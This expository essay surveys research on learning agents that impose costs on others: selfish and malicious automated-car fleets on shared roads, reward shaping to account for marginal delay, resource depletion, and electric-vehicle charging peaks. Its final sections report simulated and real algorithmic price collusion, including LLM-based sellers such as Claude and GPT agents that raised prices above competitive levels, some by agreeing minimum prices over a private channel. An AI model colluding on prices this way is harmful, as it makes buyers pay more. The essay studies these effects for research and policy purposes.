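Learning agents can also harm people who never deal with them, by using up shared resources such as road space or electricity at peak hours. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who chose the action. A driver who joins a busy road notices her own delay but not the delay she adds for everyone else. An agent whose reward depends only on her travel time has no incentive to account for that added delay either.

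### Two roads and a hundred cars

Suppose 100 cars drive into town every morning. Road A is long but wide and always takes 60 minutes. Road B is short but narrow, and the trip takes 0.6 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it. As long as fewer than 100 cars use B, it is faster than A, so drivers keep switching to it. They all end up on B, where the trip takes 60 minutes. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which traffic researchers call the user equilibrium.

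If $x$ cars take B, the total time in minutes is

$$T(x) = 60(100 - x) + 0.6x^2$$

which is lowest at $x = 50$. Half the cars then take 60 minutes and half take 30, an average of 45, and nobody is slower than before. If one more car moved to B, its driver would save 29.4 minutes. But the car would also add 0.6 minutes to each of the 50 other trips on B, which costs those drivers 30 minutes in all.

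The price of anarchy is the total travel time under selfish routing divided by the lowest possible total. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3, which is the highest ratio any road network can have when all cars are alike and delays rise in a straight line with traffic.

*The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2017) proves that that limit disappears when automated and ordinary cars share the roads. Automated cars may be able to follow one another more closely and so take up less room. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018) gives an extreme example in which they take up none. Suppose 990 automated cars and 10 ordinary cars can choose between two roads. On the first, each ordinary car adds 6 minutes to everyone's trip. The second takes 60 minutes. If everyone chooses selfishly, all 1,000 cars take the first road and need 60 minutes. If the 10 ordinary cars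 took the second road instead, they would be no slower, and the 990 automated cars would arrive almost at once. The price of anarchy is 100, and more automated cars would raise it further. It is bounded again if automation can improve travel times on every road by a factor of less than four.

### When one company owns forty of the cars

Back on roads A and B, suppose one company owns 40 of the 100 cars and minimises their total travel time, while the other 60 drivers choose for themselves. If the company sends $y$ cars by A, its total is

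$$60y + 0.6\,(40 - y)(100 - y)$$

which is lowest at $y = 20$. Road B then carries 80 cars and takes 48 minutes.

| Who chooses the routes | Cars on B | Fleet average | Other drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each driver separately** | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Fleet of 40, for its own benefit** | 80 | 54 | 48 | 50.4 |
| **Fleet of 40, for everyone's benefit** | 60 | 60 | 36 | 45.6 |
| **A planner who directs all 100 cars** | 50 | | | 45 |

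The company's selfishness helps everyone here because its cars delay one another, so moving some of them to A speeds up those that stay on B. Forty automated cars with separate owners would not produce this improvement, since each would do at least as well by staying on B.

The other drivers gain more than the fleet's own passengers do. This could be a problem for the company, because a passenger who left the fleet and drove himself would take about 48 minutes instead of an average of 54.

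A city that could direct the same 40 cars would send them all by A. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) studies central routing of this kind, in which some cars take slower roads to bring the whole network closer to its optimum. A company would probably want payment for routing its cars this way, because its passengers' trips would again take 60 minutes.

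### Charging for the delay

A charge on B worth 30 minutes of a driver's time makes the optimum an equilibrium. With 50 cars on B, the trip takes 30 minutes, and adding the charge makes it equivalent to the 60 minutes on A, so nobody gains by switching. But the drivers are no better off than before unless they get the money back, because every trip is still equivalent to 60 minutes. The charge raises the equivalent of 1,500 minutes. Dividing this equally among the 100 drivers gives each the equivalent of 15 minutes back, which reduces each driver's total to 45 minutes.

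Under money tolls, rich drivers tend to get the fast road because they will pay more than poor drivers to save the same amount of time. Psarou (2026), in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes an alternative called Karma, in which people bid for road space in an artificial currency. Earlier research found that Karma was fairer than money tolls and achieved comparable travel times. People may find the bidding difficult, so Psarou is studying agents that learn to bid.

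The right charge also depends on who owns the cars. A company that owned all 100 would send 50 by each road without a charge, because every delay would fall on its own fleet. If the city still charged the company 30 minutes per car on B, it would send only 25 cars by that road, and the average trip would rise from 45 minutes to 48.75. *Pricing Traffic Networks with Mixed Vehicle Autonomy* (2019) analyses tolls that differ between human-driven and automated cars, but in this example the toll should differ between large fleets and independent drivers.

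### A fleet that gains at other drivers' expense

Other drivers don't always benefit from a selfish fleet. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulated 1,000 drivers choosing between a short road and a long one. They belong to a research group in Krakow, Poland, that has produced much of the recent work on learned routing. In their model, a trip on road $r$ with $q_r$ cars takes

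$$t_r = t_r^0\left(1 + \left(\frac{q_r}{Q_r}\right)^2\right)$$

where $t_r^0$ is the time on an empty road and $Q_r$ is the road's capacity. The short road takes 5 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 500 cars. The long one takes 15 minutes and has a capacity of 800.

The simulated humans learn from their own trips, but each also has a fixed personal preference between the roads. Some prefer the long road even when it is slower, so the two travel times never become equal. With the standard settings, the formulas give about 664 drivers on the short road, which takes 13.8 minutes, and the rest on the long road, which takes 17.6, for an overall average of 15.1. If a fleet replaces 50 randomly chosen drivers and sends all its cars by the short road, the fleet averages 14.3 minutes, and the average for the remaining drivers rises to 15.3, at least until some of them change roads. The overall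 average also rises.

Jamróz and colleagues found the tipping point at a fleet share of around 25%. Above it, a selfish fleet shortened trips for both groups, and the human drivers gained more, as they did on roads A and B. The result also depended on how people chose between roads. Both groups could gain when people nearly always took the faster road, but the fleet had more to exploit when strong personal tastes drove their choices. In very heavy traffic, the fleet could gain little on either road.

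They also tested a "malicious" fleet, which tried to make human drivers' trips as long as possible, and a "disruptive" fleet, which did the same while limiting its own losses. When either fleet made up a large share of vehicles, it could set off oscillations that slowed everyone down. When people could join or leave the fleet, these two aims won the most customers, presumably because they made driving oneself less attractive. The model of how people switch is simple, but the result suggests that competition for passengers may not protect other road users.

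These fleets didn't have to learn, because the operator knew the travel-time formulas and perfectly predicted how many people would take each road, which no real company could do.

### What happened when the cars had to learn

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) replaces this all-knowing operator with learning agents, on a network small enough to check the answer. The network has 22 drivers and two routes that meet at a junction, where cars on the shorter route must give way to those on the longer one. Everyone does best if all 22 take the shorter route. This is also the equilibrium, so the drivers have no conflict of interest. Once the simulated humans had learned to do this, 10 of them became automated cars, which had to learn it again by reinforcement learning.

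Only two of seven standard algorithms converged to the best outcome, IPPO, in which each car learns independently, and MAPPO, which trains the cars jointly. The five that did not were independent Q-learning with neural networks (IDQN), two versions of soft actor-critic, and VDN and QMIX, which split a team's value among its members. Psarou notes that even the successful algorithms needed training equivalent to several years of commuting.

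The junction helps explain why such an easy problem is hard to learn. Cars on the longer route have right of way, so a car that tries it delays cars on the shorter one. In a sample from a later study of the same network, a car on the shorter route was held up for 21 seconds by one car on the longer route and 9.6 seconds by another, even though one of them had set off after it. The delayed car then records a bad result for the shorter route, which is the one it should be taking.

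The later study also measured how much this lengthens trips. After a few hundred days of training on their own travel times, automated cars took an average of 62 to 66 seconds, depending on the algorithm, and human drivers took 64 to 70. When nearly every car takes the shorter route, the averages are about 57 seconds for automated cars and 51 for human drivers. The human drivers made the right choice throughout, but their trips were at least a quarter longer than necessary.

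More realistic conditions made learning harder. According to Psarou, when the researchers varied departure times and traffic flow at random and let the human drivers adapt, the agents failed to find the best outcome even after extensive training. They also failed on a map of the German city of Ingolstadt, where travel times kept fluctuating.

*URB* (2025), a benchmark from the same group, covers 29 networks. It compared four learning algorithms with three baselines when 40% of cars were automated, and the learning algorithms rarely did better than human routing. These results count against the idea that automated cars will relieve congestion simply by learning better routes. They also make it seem less likely that such cars would exploit other drivers as skilfully as the all-knowing fleet did.

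### Selfish, social and hostile aims

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compares six aims for automated cars on the road network of Csömör, a small Hungarian town. In the simulation, 1,200 human drivers each learn to choose among three routes for 1,000 days, and then automated cars replace 377 of them. Each automated car trains its own neural network by Q-learning and doesn't communicate with the others. For the next 3,000 days only the automated cars learn, and for the final 2,000 days the human drivers adapt as well.

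The table compares travel times at the end with those before automation. Positive figures mean shorter trips.

| Aim of each automated car | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish**: shorten its own trip | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| **Collaborative**: its own and other automated cars' trips | +4.28% | −0.71% | +0.86% |
| **Competitive**: its own trip, and lengthen humans' trips | +4.59% | −0.75% | +0.93% |
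| **Social**: its own and everyone's trips | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
| **Altruistic**: everyone's trips | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
| **Malicious**: lengthen humans' trips | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

The four aims that include a car's own trip gave almost the same result. The automated cars crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers had to give up their usual ones. Human drivers lost little on average, but the loss varied a good deal with where they were going, and some gained. The malicious cars did real damage to human drivers but more to themselves. Many took the longest of the three routes between one pair of places, probably because it has priority at a junction near the destination, so cars on it could hold up traffic on the other two.

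The altruistic cars were rewarded for reducing everyone's average travel time, but the average got worse. Credit assignment is a likely reason. One car's route barely changes an average over hundreds of trips, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of all the others. This would also explain why the social cars behaved so much like the selfish ones, since they could readily influence only the half of their reward that came from their own trip. With only three runs per aim, the small differences between the first four rows may be due to chance.

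Some benefits of automation also shrink as more people adopt it. In *RouteRL*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) used the program of the same name to simulate traffic in Manhattan. They found that automated cars arrived sooner than human drivers whatever the automated cars' aim, but that this advantage was smaller when 20% of cars were automated than when 12.5% were.

### Rewards that count the effect on others

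A difference reward is meant to solve the credit assignment problem. It compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent:

$$D_i = G(u) - G(u^{-i})$$

Here $u$ is the list of everyone's routes, $u^{-i}$ is the same list with car $i$ removed, and $G$ is the score for the whole system. If $G$ is minus the total travel time and $e_j$ is the travel time of car $j$, this becomes

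$$D_i = -e_i(u) - m_i(u), \qquad m_i(u) = \sum_{j \neq i}\left(e_j(u) - e_j(u^{-i})\right)$$

The sum $m_i$ is the car's marginal cost, the delay it causes to everyone else. The reward therefore works like the toll on road B, except that the car loses points instead of money. With 50 cars on B, each car there scores $-30 - 29.4 = -59.4$, and each car on A scores $-60$. A car that moved from A to B would score $-60.6$, so it stays on A.

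The term $G(u^{-i})$ does not depend on car $i$'s route, so changing route alters the car's reward by exactly as much as it alters the total. If every car has this reward, the cars are playing a potential game with potential function $G$, and the social optimum is one of its equilibria.

The Krakow group uses a version with an adjustable weight:

$$r_i = -e_i - \beta m_i$$

A car with $\beta = 0$ is selfish, and $\beta = 1$ gives the difference reward. In October 2025, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested a similar reward, which also limits how much any single delay can count. On the network with 22 drivers, they used a very high weight of 200:

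| Algorithm | Automated cars, selfish → social | Human drivers, selfish → social |
|---|---|---|
| **UCB** | 65.7 → 57.9 seconds | 65.1 → 51.2 seconds |
| **MAPPO** | 62.0 → 57.7 seconds | 64.4 → 51.1 seconds |
| **IDQN** | 64.1 → 59.2 seconds | 70.3 → 51.7 seconds |

UCB (upper confidence bound), a simpler method, favours routes that have done well or that it has seldom tried. All three algorithms now came close to the best outcome, so everyone gained.

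Psarou and colleagues also argue that the extra term speeds up learning without changing the equilibrium. This holds on their small network because the best route for each car is also the best for everyone else. On roads A and B, where these routes differ, the same term with $\beta = 1$ reduces the number of cars on B at equilibrium from 100 to 50, as intended.

Their test on a larger network, Saint-Arnoult, had 111 drivers and 10 automated cars. The social reward cut total travel time from 27,494 seconds to 27,489, or about a twentieth of a second per driver. Six of the 10 automated cars had shorter trips. As a group they saved 7.2 seconds, and one car accounted for 7.1 of those seconds. These savings are too small to show that the reward works on real road networks.

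*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and much more informative test, which simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins, a French town. Human drivers chose among four routes for 300 days, and then automated cars replaced some of them. Each automated car learned independently for 10,000 days with the REINFORCE algorithm. The table gives the results for Ingolstadt with 40% of cars automated and $\beta = 0.1$. Positive figures again mean shorter trips than before automation.

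| Cars with the social reward | Human drivers | Automated cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| **All automated cars** | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |
| **The 40% with most influence on traffic** | −1.25% | +3.78% | +0.76% |
| **The 10% with most influence on traffic** | −1.50% | +3.78% | +0.61% |

The social reward removed about a third of the harm to human drivers, who were still worse off than before automation. Psarou and colleagues also report that the automated cars do better when they act socially, but the gain is only 0.05 percentage points, while results for these cars varied by about 0.7 points between runs. The evidence therefore shows at most that acting socially did little harm to the automated cars' results on average.

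The burden was less evenly spread when only some cars had the social reward. When 10% of them had it, their trips became 0.18% longer than before automation, while the selfish cars' trips became 4.21% shorter. If the cars had separate owners, few would volunteer to use the social reward. A company that owned the whole fleet could spread the burden across its cars, but it would still need a reason to care about other drivers. A city could provide that reason by charging each car for its marginal cost.

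Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 improved the result for human drivers by another 0.1 points but worsened it by 1.3 points for automated cars and by 0.5 points overall. This is surprising because, in theory, a weight of 1 aligns each car's reward exactly with total travel time. The problem may lie in the learning rather than the incentive. Marginal cost adds up changes in more than a thousand trips. Many of these changes are tiny or accidental, and a higher weight amplifies this noise along with the useful signal.

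Computing the reward also requires many extra simulations, because the program has to rerun each day's traffic once for every automated car, with that car removed. In Ingolstadt this took 4.1 million extra simulations. Restricting the reward to the 40% of cars with the most influence cut the number to about 2.5 million, including the 800,000 needed to identify those cars.

### No accurate model of human drivers

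Ten thousand days is 27 years of daily driving, so most of the learning would have to happen in simulation. But the simulated drivers may behave differently from real ones. In *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial*, the 2026 version of the paper on harm to urban traffic, Psarou, Akman and colleagues stress that no accurate model of human routing exists. Training on real streets instead could disrupt traffic, and people would adapt to the cars in unpredictable ways. The researchers want city authorities to monitor and evaluate the routing algorithms that car companies propose.

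Without a good model of human drivers, a simulation could get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size. In the simulations by Jamróz and colleagues, whether a selfish fleet helped or harmed other drivers depended partly on how strong people's tastes were. Both studies of social rewards fixed the humans' habits before the automated cars began to learn, so neither could show how people would respond. The 100-car highway test near Nashville couldn't show this either, because it didn't involve route choice.

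### Learning to use up a common resource

An overfished lake may take years to recover, unlike a jammed road, which is clear again by night. Each agent's catch affects how much is left for later as well as how much others get now, so a one-shot payoff table is not enough to model the problem.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied social dilemmas as Markov games, in which cooperation and defection are whole policies that agents have to learn. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam to temporarily remove the other from play. Independent Q-learners mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. A designer who tested them only with plentiful apples might have missed this change in behavior.

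In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are that close. The wolves learned to hunt together more often when this distance or the bonus for joint captures was larger. Leibo and colleagues then played cooperative and uncooperative learned policies against one another and put the average scores in a payoff table. Depending on the settings, the table matched the prisoner's dilemma (the structure of the boiler game), the Stag Hunt, or chicken (another name for Hawk-Dove).

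Perolat and colleagues extended this work to a resource that can run out. Apples in their game grow back faster when more apples are nearby, as *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) explains, so a bare patch stays bare.

Whether an agent gains by holding back can depend on how many agents share the resource. Suppose a patch grows 10 new apples a night as long as at least 20 are left unpicked. If two agents split the new apples, each gets 5 a day, which adds up to 50 with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that strips the patch gets at most 30 apples, once, so it does better to hold back if the other agent does. With ten agents, each gets only one apple a day, which adds up to 10, and an agent does better to strip the patch even if the other nine hold back.

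In the simulations by Perolat and colleagues, agents could again remove one another from play. Some learned to keep others away from a patch of apples, which let the apples regrow but left them unequally shared. Later researchers have tried to produce restraint without exclusion, for example by giving agents different social preferences or letting them reward one another. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) continues this work with incentives for settings where the rewards change. All of this evidence comes from simulated worlds, usually small ones.

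### A cheap hour that becomes the new peak

A price meant to prevent congestion can cause it if many devices respond in the same way. Suppose a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes draws 1,600 kilowatts at its evening peak and 400 after midnight. Then 300 of the homes buy electric cars, each of which needs three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. To keep the charging out of the evening, the electricity supplier offers a cheap rate from midnight to six, and every charger learns to start at midnight. Demand jumps to $400 + 300 \times 7 = 2{,}500$ kilowatts, 56% above the evening peak.

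If half the chargers waited until three, the night-time peak would be only 1,450 kilowatts, and every car would still be ready by six. But the owners would pay the same either way, so the chargers aren't rewarded for learning to wait. Software agents can similarly flood a shared job queue when many submit work at the same moment.

Random delays protect the grid by making the jump less sudden. British regulations that took effect in 2022 require home chargers to wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before they respond. With that delay, all 300 cars in the example would still be charging together from ten past midnight until three. A delay spread over three hours would do much more to lower the peak.

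The supplier could instead set separate prices for the two halves of the night and charge more for the half that was busier the night before. If every charger responds, all 300 move together, and the 2,500-kilowatt peak alternates between the two halves. If only a fifth of the chargers in the more expensive half switch each night, the two groups soon become more equal in size, then keep swinging between about 133 and 167 cars. The peak is then about 1,570 kilowatts, slightly below the evening's. Slower adjustment helps, as it did in the road population that Bielawski and colleagues studied, but here it leaves a small permanent swing.

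Real demand would be less uniform, since cars come home with different amounts of charge and some owners ignore prices. This would stagger when cars finish charging, but most would still start at midnight. A company that controlled all 300 chargers could assign half of them to each period. If several companies controlled them, each would need to know the others' plans or pay a price that rose as more cars booked the same hour.

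## How pricing agents reach high prices without an agreement

Customers pay more when sellers hold back from undercutting one another. Companies that agree to do this form a cartel, but sellers can also reach high prices without an agreement if each reacts to what the others charge, which economists call tacit collusion. In simulations, learning agents regularly arrive at supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above what one-shot competition between the same sellers would produce. Researchers disagree about why, and the field evidence covers only a few markets.

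### Two sellers who learn by trial and error

The best-known experiment is the one that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran with two simulated sellers. The sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same moment in every period. Buyers choose one of the products or neither. Seller $i$'s sales are

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

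where $p_i$ is its price and 2 is the quality of each product. The smaller the 0.25, the more readily buyers switch to save a little money. The 1 at the end stands for buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so seller $i$'s profit is $(p_i - 1)q_i$.

In the single-period Nash equilibrium, both agents charge 1.473 and each earns 0.223. Their combined profit is highest when both charge 1.925, which earns each of them 0.337.

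Each seller is an independent Q-learner that chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Its state consists only of the two sellers' prices in the previous period, so there are $15 \times 15 = 225$ possible states. It keeps 3,375 estimates of future profit, one for each combination of state and price, and after each period it updates the estimate for the state it was in and the price it charged.

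The main version uses a learning rate of 0.15, which sets how far an estimate moves in one update, and a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.32 and the best estimate in the new state is 6. The target for the update is then $0.32 + 0.95 \times 6 = 6.02$. The estimate moves 15% of the way there, to 5.15, and the other 3,374 estimates do not change.

The agents can't communicate, and they start with no knowledge of the demand formula. At first they choose prices at random. The probability of a random choice in period $t$ is $e^{-\beta t}$, where $\beta$ is 0.000004, so it falls to 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. The rest of the time, each agent charges the price with the highest estimate. A session ends when both agents' preferred prices in every state have stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran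 1,000 sessions for each experiment.

### The collusion index

A collusion index measures how far a market has moved from the competitive outcome, scored 0, towards full collusion, scored 1. With prices, it is

$$\frac{\text{average price} - \text{competitive price}}{\text{monopoly price} - \text{competitive price}}$$

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and found an average price of about 1.775. The index is therefore $(1.775 - 1.473)/(1.925 - 1.473) = 0.302/0.452$, or about 0.67.

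Calvano and colleagues use profits instead of prices in the formula, and report 0.85 for their main version. The two figures describe almost the same outcome. If both sellers charge 1.775, each earns 0.322, which gives a profit index of about 0.87. Profits change little near the monopoly price, so sellers can get most of the gain from collusion by charging well below it. The profit index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed.

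### The case for reward and punishment

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the agents may have failed to discover that undercutting pays. Economists usually reserve the term "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding each other for keeping prices up and punishing cuts. To look for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues let the agents finish learning, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and watched what followed.

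If two agents both charge about 1.78 and one cuts its price to 1.62, its profit rises from 0.322 to 0.353. In the next period, the other agent cuts its price by about 13%, to 1.54, and the first agent charges about the same. Each then earns roughly 0.250. Compared with keeping its price at 1.78, the first agent gains 0.031 in one period and loses 0.072 in the next, and prices usually take five to seven periods to recover. In the simulations, more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

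Other results fit this reading. After a small forced price cut, both agents cut their prices further, which would be odd if prices were merely drifting back to a resting point. Agents that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish price cuts, learned to price almost competitively. Agents that gave little weight to future profit also had a low index, 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35. Rounding to the nearest available price could account for 0.12 of that. Profits were higher in the learning settings where punishment was harsher.

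Calvano and colleagues also checked whether each agent's final pricing rule was a best response to the other's. In about half the sessions, both agents' rules were best responses, at least in the states they visited. In the rest, the agents gave up very little profit.

### An audit with learning switched off

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of pricing agents and then froze their policies. They confirmed that forcing an agent to cut its price for one period usually brings a price war and doesn't pay, which was true in 92% of pairs. But when they forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, which benefits its rival, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs, and both prices then returned to their old level.

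The return to earlier prices may mean little. In a frozen pair, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so prices must end up at a fixed point or in a repeating cycle. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led to the same fixed point or cycle, so prices would return to it after a disturbance, whatever the cause. Calvano and colleagues found the same in 92% of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the agents reliably resume cooperation.

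An example from another experiment shows that these two tests don't rule out punishment. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) used a Q-learned rule for a simpler market in which prices are whole numbers and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The rule charges 4 if both sellers last charged 4 or both last charged 1, and otherwise charges 1. Two copies of it return to 4 from any starting point, and a rise to 5 triggers the same price war as a cut to 3. The rule still deters cuts, because a seller that undercuts it gains 60 in one period and loses 90 in the next.

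Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze one agent's policy and calculated the most profitable plan for the other over all future periods, allowing for every reaction by the frozen agent. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the agent's own policy. For an agent earning 0.322 a period, that would be equivalent to earning 0.378, which is more than an equal share of the monopoly profit, so some of the gain would have to come from the other seller. Both agents were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The price war therefore makes a brief price cut unprofitable, but there are more profitable ways to cheat, which the agents never find because they have stopped exploring.

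This is hard to reconcile with the finding that half the original sessions ended in an equilibrium. Part of the difference may come from training, since the 1,024 pairs stopped after two million periods whether or not they had settled. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain fell to 10.4%. They also suggest that the original check looked at only one changed step at a time. But Calvano and colleagues describe that check as a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy, which should also cover longer plans. Running the new calculation on a large set of fully settled pairs would help resolve the disagreement.

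A re-matching test checks whether an agent can collude with an agent it did not train with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took agents from different training runs, froze their learning, and put them in the same market. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, although all the agents had learned in the same way. A similar test in the original experiment left learning on, and the profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 before partly recovering. The agents had learned a habit that was specific to the pair and did not carry over to another market. When matched with a seller programmed to keep prices high until a rival cut its price, and then to punish the cut forever, 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods.

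### High prices without threats

Limited exploration may explain high prices if punishment doesn't. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted agents learn competitive prices if, after each period, they also update their estimates for the prices they didn't charge. An ordinary Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it charged. It may try a low price a few times while its rival is choosing at random, record a poor result and never try that price again. Hansen and colleagues got supracompetitive prices from even simpler algorithms that couldn't punish a rival.

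Banchio and Mantegazza propose that the agents make correlated errors. Suppose two agents' prices happen to rise and fall together. When both charge 1.473, each records a profit of 0.223, and when both charge 1.775, each records 0.322, so both estimate that the higher price is more profitable. They have no record of charging less while the other stays at 1.775, which would earn the most. The two agents' errors reinforce each other without either agent threatening the other.

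Both sides agree that prices in this simulated market are well above the competitive level, that a single brief price cut is seldom profitable, and that agents mostly stop coordinating when their partner changes. Buyers pay the same whatever the cause, but the cause matters to anyone trying to prevent high prices, because an attempt to remove threats will achieve little if there are none.

The size of the effect also depends on the experimenter's choices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the length of training the same and varied the number of prices the agents could choose from. The price index was 0.64 with 15 prices, 0.33 with 50, and 0.23 with 200.

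### Petrol stations and online shops

The most direct field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that adopting pricing software did not raise a station's margin when it had no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, put that rise at almost 40% compared with similar markets where no station had adopted the software.

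Stations don't announce what software they use, so the team inferred adoption from public price data. They measured how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which it changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when AI pricing software became widely available, according to trade publications.

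The stations that adopted the software may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their margins. The study therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a stand-in for the head office's decision to support the software, which is less likely to depend on conditions at any one station. This method gives an average rise in margins of about 15%. The estimate would be misleading if head offices had made other changes at the same time that also raised margins.

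The pattern suggests weaker competition. If the software merely forecast demand better, it should also have helped stations that adopted it alone or had no rival. Once every station in a market had adopted it, they were more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut by cutting their own prices.

None of this shows which algorithm the stations used, since either a reinforcement learning agent or a fixed rule such as "match the cheapest rival within five minutes" could produce sharp changes in pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov point out that it is also unknown whether competing stations had bought the same product. If they had, the supplier could have coordinated their prices by pooling their data, without the agents having to learn anything from one another. The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can raise prices, but weak evidence that it does so the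 way the simulated Q-learners do.

Automated pricing is also common online. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Normann and colleagues report that, more recently, Calzolari and Hanspach found that 27% of companies supplying repricing software say their algorithms learn by themselves.

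Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, summarises two studies of online prices. Musolff found patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, and Brown and MacKay found that prices rise for all sellers when some have faster pricing technology than others. Speed can have this effect without any learning. Suppose one shop changes its prices once a day and its rival can respond within minutes. If the slow shop undercuts its rival, the rival will match the new price before many customers have seen it. The slow shop gains almost nothing from the cut, so it may as well keep its price high.

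### Language models as sellers

A language-model agent starts with what it learned about markets in training, so it doesn't need a million periods of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 in the two-seller market described above and told them to maximise long-run profit. As Lee recounts, the agents soon reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' written plans included concerns about starting a price war.

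Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. The evidence of collusion is weaker without the channel, because sellers with equal costs may also match prices when they compete fiercely, and the report doesn't give the gap between the matched prices and cost.

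Those agents were all versions of one company's model. Lee tested what happens when competitors use different models. The market had four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The models were cheap versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek with their reasoning set to the minimum, so the results may not hold for stronger models. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods. The table shows averages for the last 50 periods.

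| Sellers | Price | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude** | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| **Four Gemini** | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| **Four DeepSeek** | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| **Four GPT** | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 2.08 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 1.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| **One of each** | 1.41 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

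The GPT sellers' profit index is below zero because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, not because the sellers were competing. An authority that looked only at profits would have missed that customers were paying more than a cartel would have charged.

Threats of retaliation don't seem to explain the high prices of Claude and Gemini sellers. A seller that cut to 1.50 while the other three charged 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Yet after the first 30 periods, Claude sellers cut their own price only 18% of the time when a rival newly undercut them, and Gemini sellers 22%. Opening prices mattered a lot. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, and prices then fell quickly and levelled off, except in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, where they stayed at 3.00 and each seller earned less than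 half the competitive profit.

Using different models didn't reliably lower prices. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets where every agent used the same model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one agent per model seemed much more competitive, but the result wasn't statistically significant after Lee's correction for testing seven mixtures. Within mixed markets, Gemini did the most to keep prices up but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took more of the customers.

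### Time, unfamiliar rivals and new competitors

Sceptics have long objected that Q-learners learn too slowly to matter. At one price change an hour, a million periods would take 114 years. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a deep-learning method called soft actor-critic on the same two-seller market. The method can choose any price in the range, and its neural networks use each experience to update estimates for similar prices too. Some pairs learned to sustain high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly changes. Frick reports that margins in Germany took a couple of years to rise.

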